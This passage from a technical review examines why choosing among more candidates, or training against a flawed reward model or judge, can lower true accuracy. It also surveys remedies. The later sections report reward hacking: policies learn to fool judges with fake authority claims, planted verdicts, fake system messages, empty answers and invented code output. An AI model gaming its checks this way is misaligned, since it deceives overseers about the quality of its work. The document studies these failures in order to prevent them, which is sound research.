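| 10 | 90.4% | 95.2% | 98.0% | over 99% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 76.0% | 98.0% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 99.3% | 98.0% | over 99% |

Testing with a few more candidates would separate these four, but Dorner and colleagues show that no fixed number is enough in general. For any scorer whose accuracy does not approach 100 percent, and any number of candidates $n$, two other scorers exist with practically the same accuracy up to $n$. As more candidates are added, the accuracy of one eventually falls to zero, while that of the other eventually reaches 100 percent. Testing a scorer with 16 candidates therefore doesn't guarantee how it will perform with 1,000.

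The theorem covers every possible scorer, including very contrived ones, so prediction may be easier for the scorers people actually use. In Gui and colleagues' tests on real reward models, ordinary pairwise accuracy predicted well which combinations of task and reward model would benefit from a limit on $N$.

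## How often does choosing from more candidates make results worse, and when should one stop?

In most settings researchers have tested, drawing more candidates raises average accuracy or leaves it about level. Clear declines occur mainly where the scorer ranks answers poorly to begin with. Accuracy can also fall steeply on some problems while the average keeps rising.

### The first two curves

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of solutions a 6-billion-parameter verifier had to choose from. Accuracy on GSM8K rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They suggested that a larger search eventually turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Maths answers are either right or wrong, so this measure of quality doesn't depend on another model. But the result is a single curve for a single verifier, and it doesn't show what the wrongly favoured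 solutions had in common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to plot many such curves without collecting a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" scorer in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold scorer. They then optimised against a small model and tracked the gold score.

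They measured optimisation pressure by how far the output distribution had moved from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the Kullback–Leibler divergence depends only on $N$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Two simple formulas fitted the gold score $R$, one for best-of-N and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

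Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the size and training data of the small reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$ and tested it up to $N = 60{,}000$, where it still predicted the gold score well.

The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The divergence grows with the logarithm of $N$, so the decline is slow as $N$ increases. If the peak were at a divergence of 4, it would occur at about 150 candidates. About 80 percent of the peak gain would remain at 10,000 candidates, and all of it would be gone at about 24 million.

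Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than selection did for the same gain, so divergence from the starting policy is not comparable between the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. A penalty on divergence worked only like stopping training earlier. Training the small reward models on more comparisons reduced the decline in gold score, although below roughly 2,000 comparisons they learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

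The decline in this experiment also implies that the small models' errors were not independent and Gaussian, because errors of that kind cannot cause a decline, as the previous section explained.

The weakness of this design is that it relies on the gold model to measure quality. If the gold and small models both prefer long answers, longer answers get higher gold scores, and any harm from that preference cannot appear as a decline. The curves therefore show how a small model departs from a larger one, and are weaker evidence of how either departs from human judgement.

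A recent study repeated the experiment with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and looked more closely at the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy satisfies

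$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, further selection cannot raise the limit on the gain. More data raises it only slowly: with $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 38 percent.

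For best-of-N, this implies that the useful number of candidates grows with the amount of preference data. A formula of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. It describes where the gain levels off, but doesn't predict how far accuracy falls if a system keeps adding candidates past that point.

### Sixty-five combinations of task and reward model

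Gui and colleagues provide the broadest count of real declines. They used PPE, a public benchmark with 32 answers to each prompt from four language models: Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. Its five tasks cover competition maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and precise instructions, with about 500 prompts each. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of model and task. Every answer can be verified, so no gold scorer is needed.

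A fixed pool also removes most of the sampling noise. Rank the $K$ answers to a prompt from lowest to highest score. Best-of-N returns the answer at rank $j$ if the draw includes it and all the other answers drawn rank lower. The probability of this is

$$w_j = \frac{N}{K} \times \frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{K-1}{N-1}}$$

Adding up $w_j$ over the correct answers gives the exact expected accuracy for any $N$. For example, with 32 answers and $N = 8$, the highest-scoring answer has a one-quarter probability of being selected, because it appears in a quarter of all draws and is selected whenever it appears.

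To find scorers with a problem at the top, they calculated the *tail excess*, the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers minus the accuracy of all answers:

$$E_{\text{tail}} = \text{accuracy of the top 4} - \text{accuracy of all 32}$$

If one of the four highest-scoring answers is correct and half of the whole pool is correct, the tail excess is 25% − 50% = −25 percentage points. A negative value means that the highest-scoring answers are correct less often than answers picked at random from the pool.

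The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all of them on MBPP+, the programming task.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Correct–wrong pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Points lost from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |
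| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |

Only Eurus 7B met the strict definition of a downturn, which requires a statistically clear drop after a peak above $N = 1$. For four of the other scorers, results were best when the scorer wasn't used.

A strict downturn occurred in only one of the 65 combinations, and harm of any kind in only six. But all the harm was on the programming task, where six of the 13 reward models did harm, so the overall figure is a poor guide for a team building a coding assistant.

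These failures are also easier to detect than the flaw in the previous section's example, where the scorer got 98 percent of pairs right. All six reward models rank programs at close to chance or worse, so an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed the problem.

Whether choosing from more candidates helps depends on the language model that wrote them as well as on the reward model. The top answers according to Eurus were 13 points more accurate than average for programs by Llama 3 8B, but 13 points less accurate than average for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. With Haiku, accuracy fell by 18 points between its peak and $N = 32$. The other five reward models in the table also made results worse for some of the language models but not others. No value of $N$ is therefore safe for a reward model with every policy.

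The benchmark stops at 32 candidates, and its answers and reward models date from 2024 or earlier. Gui and colleagues extended the range in a second experiment, in which Qwen2.5 7B wrote 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a set of 500 harder maths problems. Four newer reward models scored the answers. When they were given the question and answer as normal, none of the eight curves, one for each reward model on each problem set, had a statistically clear downturn. The largest drop by $N = 256$ was 0.7 points.

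### Rising averages and declining problems

Yano and colleagues used many more candidates, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. The problems come from mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming. For each value of $N$, they repeatedly drew $N$ of the 10,000 answers and used a reward model to choose one. They also report accuracy separately for the cases where adding candidates eventually makes results worse.

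| Reward model | All cases, best of 32 | All cases, best of 8,192 | Declining cases, best of 32 | Declining cases, best of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Average accuracy rises up to 8,192 candidates for each of these reward models, while accuracy on the declining cases falls by up to 13 points. The researchers selected those cases because they decline, so a fall is expected. The size of the fall is more informative, because it means that a scorer can choose a wrong answer almost every time on a problem that the policy sometimes solves.

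Their theory suggests that such problems should be common. In 71 percent of cases, correct answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the wider spread. If the scores are Gaussian, this guarantees that choosing from more candidates will eventually make results worse. The averages above show no such collapse, perhaps because the turning point often lies beyond 8,192 candidates or because the highest scores don't follow a Gaussian distribution. On one set of maths problems, the scores that Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model gave to wrong answers passed a test for a Gaussian distribution only 9 percent of the time.

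Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used three reward models to choose among up to 512 answers by Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K. Accuracy rose and then fell with all three as the number of candidates grew. With their main reward model, from OpenAssistant, it dropped from 79.3 percent at the best number of candidates to 71.5 percent at 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, it dropped from 17.3 to 1.7 percent.

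Some of this may be due to formatting. Yu and colleagues reproduce a high-scoring wrong answer that lacks the final line the prompt asked for. The 1.7 percent on BIG-Bench Hard is also lower than random guessing would achieve on its many multiple-choice tasks, which is hard to explain by bad reasoning alone. A reward model that favours a long explanation over the required format is still wrong, but a stricter prompt or a simple format check could prevent much of the damage.

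The policy probably matters too. Gui and colleagues also tested one of the three reward models, Skywork's 1-billion-parameter Llama model, on GSM8K. When it chose among answers by Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy dropped by less than a point up to $N = 256$, and the drop could easily be chance.

### What a downturn reveals about its cause

Choosing from more candidates can lower accuracy only if, at some point in the score range, higher-scoring answers are less accurate on average than lower-scoring ones. A clear drop therefore proves that the scorer has a flaw in its top scores. It does not show which cue raised those scores, because the accuracy curve depends only on how the answers rank and whether they are correct.

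An experiment on MATH-500 shows how easy it is to misjudge the cause. Gui and colleagues kept the same 256 answers to each problem and changed only the reward model's input. In the answer-only version, the input was just the answer. In the masked version, "[Question omitted]" replaced the question. In the shuffled version, each answer came with the question from a different problem.

| Reward model | Input | Correct–wrong pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Points lost by N = 256 |
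|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Answer only | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Masked question | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Shuffled question | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | Question and answer | 81.2% | 256 | none |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | Answer only | 79.9% | 256 | none |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | Masked question | 79.2% | 256 | none |
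| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | Shuffled question | 63.9% | 8 | 2.3 |

The 6-point loss is the only one in the table that is clearly more than chance, with a 95 percent interval from 3.2 to 8.8 points. The downturn disappears in the masked version, which hides the question just as completely. This is evidence against the explanation that Tülu relied on superficial cues because it had to judge without the question.

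A reward model normally reads a user's message followed by an assistant's reply. The masked version keeps this layout, but the answer-only version presents the answer as the *user's* message, with no reply to judge. The unusual role is therefore a more likely cause than the missing question. This is an inference, because nobody tested the role alone, for example by putting both the question and the answer in the user's message.

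Length is not an obvious cause either. In the answer-only version, the top 1 percent of Tülu's answers were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were less likely to have a clearly marked final answer. When the question was included, the top answers were more likely to have one.

In the masked rows, both reward models rank correct solutions above wrong ones almost as well without the question as with it. A solution often restates the problem, so a reward model can check some of the reasoning from the solution alone. The models may also rely on features that correct solutions tend to share, such as a tidy ending. Showing them the wrong question lowers their accuracy far more than showing them none.

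The failures on MBPP+ are similarly hard to attribute. The top-ranked wrong programs were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs, and slightly more likely to run without syntax errors and to contain a description of the function. They were also much more likely to come with an explanation outside the code, and less likely to include examples or tests. They look polished, which suggests that the reward models respond to polish. But these are only correlations, and a more careful language model might produce both the polish and the harder-to-spot errors. Identifying which feature the reward models respond to requires changing that feature while keeping the program's behaviour fixed.

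However, a developer can limit the damage without knowing the cue. Several remedies leave the scorer as it is and change only how many candidates the system draws or how it picks among them.

### Voting among the top candidates

The simplest remedy dates from the same time as the first curve. Cobbe and colleagues ranked all the solutions with the verifier, kept the few with the highest scores, and returned the final answer that most of them reached. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200.

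Voting helps because a single solution that fools the reranker can no longer decide the answer. In the previous section's example, where 1 percent of outputs contain a misleading cue, best-of-100 is right only 37 percent of the time. A vote among the top three raises this to 74 percent, and a vote among the top five to 92 percent, even if all the outputs with the cue give the same wrong answer.

The method needs no extra model and almost no computation, but it only works for questions with a short final answer that a program can compare. It also only delays the problem. With 3,200 candidates in the same example, about 32 contain the cue, so they fill most or all of the top 30 and win the vote. The number of voters therefore has to grow with the number of candidates, and choosing it well requires some problems with known answers.

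### Setting a limit with labelled answers

If developers can check the answers to a sample of prompts, they can measure the curve directly and stop at its peak. Gui and colleagues turned the tail excess into such a rule:

1. Split the prompts into two halves.
2. On one half, calculate the tail excess.
3. If it is negative, choose the $N$ with the highest accuracy on that half, from eight options between 1 and 32. Otherwise keep $N = 32$.
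4. Measure the result on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

Across all 65 combinations of task and reward model, this rule raised accuracy by 0.85 points compared with always using 32 candidates. In the six combinations with a negative tail excess, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points. For several of these six, the rule set the limit at one candidate, so the gain there came from not using the scorer at all.

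*Soft best-of-N*, which picks candidates at random but favours those with higher scores, did about as well. Gui and colleagues used labelled data to set how strongly scores affect the choice. The method gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 points in the six bad combinations.

The tail excess and ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted very well where a limit would help, and the tail excess had no statistically significant advantage. A statistic based on the spread of the top scores, which needed no labels, did worse than guessing.

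The tail excess can miss a flaw that is narrower than the tail it measures, which limits its use as a trigger. In the previous section's example, only the top 1 percent of outputs are bad, so the top eighth is still 92 percent correct and the tail excess is +42 points. The rule would keep $N = 32$, even though accuracy is 72 percent there and 93 percent at six candidates. None of the 65 real combinations clearly behaved like this, but checking the measured accuracy curve as well as the trigger would still be sensible.

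HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, calculates the peak without trying each $N$. It needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards. The method first converts each proxy score to a quantile $u$. It then finds the value of $n$ at which another small increase makes no difference to the expected true reward:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du = 0$$

where $Q(u)$ is again the mean true reward at quantile $u$, and the function multiplying it is the derivative of the winner's density with respect to $n$. For the same example, the solution is 6.06, which rounds to the six candidates that the earlier table shows as the peak.

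HedgeTune can also set the parameter $\lambda$ of soft best-of-N, which picks candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the candidate's proxy score. When $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. A third version, best-of-Poisson, sets the number of candidates by drawing a number from a Poisson distribution and adding one. Its single parameter lets developers closely approximate the best possible trade-off between proxy score and divergence.

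Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy score and true reward for the top 5 percent. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with the right $\lambda$ gave 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They then trained small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning any of the three versions could avoid the fall. The best setting was to ignore the scores when higher proxy scores went with lower true reward throughout.

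HedgeTune requires a set of labelled answers once for each combination of policy and scorer. A large $N$ can require many labels, because best-of-1,000 depends on roughly the top 0.1 percent of answers, and a random sample of 1,000 labelled answers contains only about one of those. The theory also assumes a curve with a single peak. If an average over many prompts has several peaks, the calculation could settle on the wrong one.

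### Stopping without labels

A system that is answering a new question has scores but no labels. Yano and colleagues use the scores alone to decide when to stop:

1. Draw candidates one at a time and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two bell curves to the scores so far. Treat the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the wrong answers have the wider spread, estimate the turning point $n^*$ with the formula from the previous section.
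4. Stop once there are at least 32 candidates and their number has reached the estimate. Otherwise continue to the planned maximum.
5. Return the candidate with the highest score.

With a planned maximum of 8,192 candidates, the results were as follows.

| Reward model | All cases, no stopping | All cases, early stopping | Declining cases, no stopping | Declining cases, early stopping | Cost saved |
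|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The main benefit of early stopping is that it saves a fifth to a third of the compute with almost no loss of average accuracy. In cases where more candidates make results worse, it recovers only 29 to 44 percent of what is lost by increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 8,192, evidently because the rule stops too late in many of these cases or never stops.

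The rule's weak point is the assumption in step 2 that correct answers have the higher average score. This held in 89 percent of cases, and it failed in a way that causes harmful early stopping in only 1.4 percent. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the two means reduces that to 0.4 percent, but the rule then acts in fewer of the cases where it would help.

The assumption is least safe for the scorers that most need a remedy. Most of the reward models that failed on MBPP+ ranked wrong programs above correct ones more often than not, and without labels a system cannot detect that the higher-scoring group is the wrong one. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to save computation with a scorer that has passed a test on the task, but a poor substitute for that test.

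### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic selection keeps drawing candidates but gives less weight to high scores for unusual answers. The reasoning is that a scorer is reliable on the kind of text it was trained on, and a large search turns up more text of other kinds.

In 2025, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a version of best-of-N that limits how far the distribution of chosen answers can move from the policy's own. It samples candidates and accepts each with a probability that depends on the scores. They prove that its performance doesn't fall as the number of candidates grows. According to Yu and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with theirs, the method avoids the decline but is too cautious in practice. It struggles to beat ordinary best-of-N at a well-chosen $N$ because it treats all departures from the policy alike, whether or not their scores are accurate.

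Yu and colleagues apply the penalty to each answer instead:

1. Let the policy write ordinary answers to a set of training prompts.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer.
3. For a new candidate, measure the prediction error. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike the ordinary ones.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the proxy score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

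In symbols, the new score is

$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x, y) = \hat r(x, y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x, y) - T(x, y)\rVert^2$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy score, $T$ is the reward model's internal representation, $P$ is the network's prediction of it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained the network only on GSM8K and used it on two other collections as well. Each cell in the table gives accuracy at the best $N$, followed by accuracy at $N = 512$.

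| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removes most of the decline on GSM8K and part of it elsewhere. It needs no correct answers for training, and at selection time it takes about as much computation as the scoring itself. But with 512 candidates on GSM8K, accuracy was 72.5 percent at a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0 percent at 0.8, so developers still need some labelled problems to choose a good weight.

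In the last row of the table, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model's score beats the reward model on all three collections and beats the combination on two. Much of the gain in this experiment therefore comes from relying less on a weak scorer, and part of it probably comes from choosing answers in the expected format. A stronger scorer would leave less room for improvement, and the penalty might then reduce accuracy by rejecting correct solutions that use an unusual method.

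Penalising unfamiliar answers also works poorly when the shortcut is common. If a policy uses bold type or a confident tone in most of its ordinary answers, the network learns to predict those features well, so the penalty doesn't discourage them.

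## Which shortcuts does a model learn when it is trained against a scorer?

A policy tends to first learn the shortcut that already earns it the most undeserved reward. How much a shortcut earns depends on how often the policy produces the pattern and how often the scorer wrongly accepts it. Testing the scorer alone measures only the second of these. The best evidence for this comes from a small model that researchers had deliberately taught the patterns. Some policies trained against flawed scorers never exploit the flaws.

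### How training differs from selection

Best-of-N can only return outputs the policy already produces. With eight candidates per prompt, a misleading pattern that appears in one output in 1,000 can be selected for at most about 0.8 percent of prompts, however long the system stays in use.

When the scorer rewards a pattern, the policy becomes more likely to produce it, so the pattern appears more often and earns more rewards. If a pattern started in 0.1 percent of outputs and every training step made it 10 percent more common, it would be in almost half of all outputs after 65 steps. Correct answers spread in the same way, which is why training works.

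Gao and colleagues saw quality decline under both selection and training, but a curve of average quality doesn't show which pattern the policy has learned. Identifying it requires looking at how training uses rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method from the first section, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

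If a judge gives only rewards of 1 or 0 and accepts a share $q$ of a group of $G$ responses, each accepted response has the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(G-1)(1-q)}{G\,q}}$$

For a group of eight, this gives the following values.

| Responses accepted | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
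| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Training uses only the judge's verdicts, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same advantage as a correct one. On an easy prompt, where six of the other seven responses are correct, that advantage is 0.35. On a hard prompt, the wrong answer may be the only accepted response, which makes its advantage seven times as large. If the policy can't solve the prompt, it can learn only from accepted wrong answers, because a group of eight rejections has no effect.

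### Which pattern spreads first

Consider an invented policy that sometimes writes one of three kinds of non-answer.

| Pattern | Share of outputs | False-positive rate | Wrongly rewarded, per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake approval by an expert | 0.1% | 90% | 9 |
| Bare claim to be correct | 2% | 40% | 80 |
| Blank answer | 5% | 5% | 25 |

Someone who tested only the judge would worry most about fake approvals, since the judge accepts nearly all of them. Someone who looked only at the policy would worry about blank answers. But the bare claim earns by far the most rewards, so it has the best chance of spreading first. The last column reflects the pattern's *exposure*:

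$$\text{exposure} = \text{share of outputs with the pattern} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether exposure predicts what a policy learns. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from a language-model judge, which was given the correct answer and decided whether the policy's answer matched it. A separate program also checked the answers, but its verdicts did not affect training.

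The researchers studied 14 families of non-answers, including stray symbols, random characters, unsupported claims of correctness, fake instructions to the judge, and phrases that introduce reasoning but give none. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted an example from each family on 471 problems.

The policy hardly ever wrote non-answers by itself, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by non-answers. Each family of non-answers made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples. The researchers made three versions of the policy and rotated these percentages, so every family appeared at every percentage while the judges' false-positive rates stayed the same. This let them separate the effect of the policy's habits from that of the judges' errors.

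The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each, with 256 responses per step. Twenty-four combined four judges, three policy versions, and either hard or easy problems. Nine used three other judges on hard problems, and three used a policy without seeded patterns. A family counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

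Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the family with the highest exposure was the first to increase sharply. The family with the highest false-positive rate was first in only six runs, and the family the policy produced most often was first in only two. In five runs, the first family had the highest value on neither of these two rates.

These 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent. The researchers therefore created six new versions, each with only two seeded families, which made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose pairs in which one family had the higher false-positive rate but the policy produced the other more often, and they recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the outcome in all six runs. The table shows one run for each pair.

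| Judge | Pattern | Share of outputs | False-positive rate | Expected rewards per step | First to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | False claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes, step 60 |
| | Claim of correctness with empty reasons | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Stray symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes, step 40 |
| | Announcement of reasoning | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
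| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim of correctness with empty reasons | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes, step 60 |
| | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Exposure also predicted when a family would be exploited. In the main runs, no family that started with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step was exploited, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to exploitation. The first families to count as exploited had received between 234 and 804 rewards by then.

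Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separates families that took off from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974, and the false-positive rate, which requires testing only the judge, scored 0.937. A developer who only wants a list of dangerous patterns would therefore lose little by ignoring the policy. Knowing what the policy tends to produce matters more for predicting which pattern comes first.

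### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, a pattern became common on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even patterns with more than nine expected rewards per step stayed rare.

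One reason is that an accepted wrong answer had a larger advantage on hard problems. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and almost two thirds of responses to easy ones, so the advantage was 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The researchers calculated that the advantage would still be about twice as large on hard problems under Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

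The other reason is that a pattern has to do better than the policy's average response. In the invented example, the judge accepts 40 percent of bare claims. If it accepts 20 percent of all responses to hard prompts, a bare claim is a good bet, and training reinforces it. If it accepts 65 percent of responses to easy prompts, a bare claim does worse than average, and training makes it rarer despite the rewards it collects. Lyu and colleagues capture this with a second score,

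$$\hat{p}\,\frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of outputs with the pattern, FPR is its false-positive rate and $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. This score also identified the first family in all 12 main runs with exploitation and in all six runs with two seeded families. It separated exploited from unexploited families slightly better than exposure, at 0.993.

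The correction helps to explain the one wrong prediction based on exposure. In four further runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one chosen pattern. In three of those runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern would spread next. In the fourth, the predicted pattern had a false-positive rate of 30 percent, but the judge also accepted 26 percent of ordinary responses, so the pattern had almost no advantage over them and never spread. The second score also failed to predict the pattern that did spread, but it ranked that pattern second, while exposure ranked it third.

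The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, and no run controlled for this. Difficulty is the likely explanation because of how the advantage is calculated, but other explanations are still possible.

### When a second pattern takes over

Another pattern can later replace the first one to spread. In the invented example, once bare claims fill most of each group, the average acceptance rate moves towards 40 percent. The judge accepts fake approvals 90 percent of the time, which is now far above average, so they will replace the bare claims if the policy still occasionally writes a fake approval.

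Lyu and colleagues saw a second family rise sharply in six of their runs, each time with a higher false-positive rate than the first. In the second run in the table above, announcements of reasoning rose sharply ten steps after stray symbols did and had replaced them by the end. In the first run, the policy had stopped writing the better-rewarded pattern, so the less-rewarded one stayed. Exposure at the start is therefore a poor guide to where a long run ends. The judge's false-positive rates are probably a better one, though the evidence is only six runs.

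### How often this happens without seeding

Lyu and colleagues' study is poor evidence of how common the problem is. Before the researchers seeded any patterns, only 19 of 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 families. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given less than 0.03 rewards per step, about a seventieth of the lowest starting exposure of any pattern that was the first to take off in its run. The three runs without seeded patterns showed no exploitation, although they used the most vulnerable judge. Extending the researchers' timing formula far beyond their data would put the start of exploitation at roughly 10,000 steps.

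In most of the other main runs, non-answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, a share no developer would choose on purpose. The study also covers only one small policy and patterns the researchers already knew. A larger policy might learn other patterns that their detectors would miss.

Other policies have found shortcuts by themselves. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly because the policy learned to return empty answers. In another, 94 percent of outputs became the same opening phrase. They also describe exceptions. Some wrong code passed incomplete tests for small Python programs, but these errors didn't become more frequent over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems didn't fall. When other researchers planted eight biases in a judge, the policy exploited six of them after 68 to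 478 steps and never found the other two.

How much harm a pattern does depends partly on what it replaces. The non-answers in Lyu and colleagues' study replace the whole solution. Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic checkers that accepted any response containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it before mostly normal working, and accuracy levelled off at 64 percent, compared with 86 percent under a correct checker. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code and made up its output, and accuracy fell below 1 percent. When the researchers tried many short phrases, harmful phrases that the policy rarely wrote became even rarer. This fits the idea of exposure, since a phrase must appear in a response to be rewarded.

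A scorer that wrongly rejects good answers also changes how a model responds. When a checker rejected every response in English, one model learned to do arithmetic in Chinese. Another repeated English words until the language detector misclassified the text. Both models still improved at arithmetic because correct answers could earn a reward, but they improved later than usual.

### A more accurate verifier can be easier to exploit

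Developers often choose a verifier by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, found that this can backfire. They fine-tuned a small reasoning model used as a verifier to judge maths answers more concisely. A simple program first accepted all answers that matched the reference, and the verifier judged only the rest. On those harder answers, fine-tuning raised precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) from 68 to 73 percent and recall (the share of right answers it accepted) from 49 to 62 percent.

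They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against each version of the verifier, without seeding any patterns. With the original verifier, the training reward stayed close to an independent assessment by GPT-4o. With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, but GPT-4o's assessment did not. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or long, meaningless text.

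Huang and colleagues afterwards tested the verifiers on 13 kinds of non-answer. These are some of the false-positive rates:

| Kind of non-answer | Original verifier | Fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|
| False claims of authority | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Claims of correctness with empty reasons | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| Symbols only | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Meaningless text | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Verdicts planted in the answer | 5.3% | 16.1% |

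Fine-tuning made most of these errors more common but halved the rate for meaningless text, one of the two patterns that the policy learned. Each figure averages many different examples, so it may hide one that nearly always works. Lyu and colleagues found that a single example can differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points.

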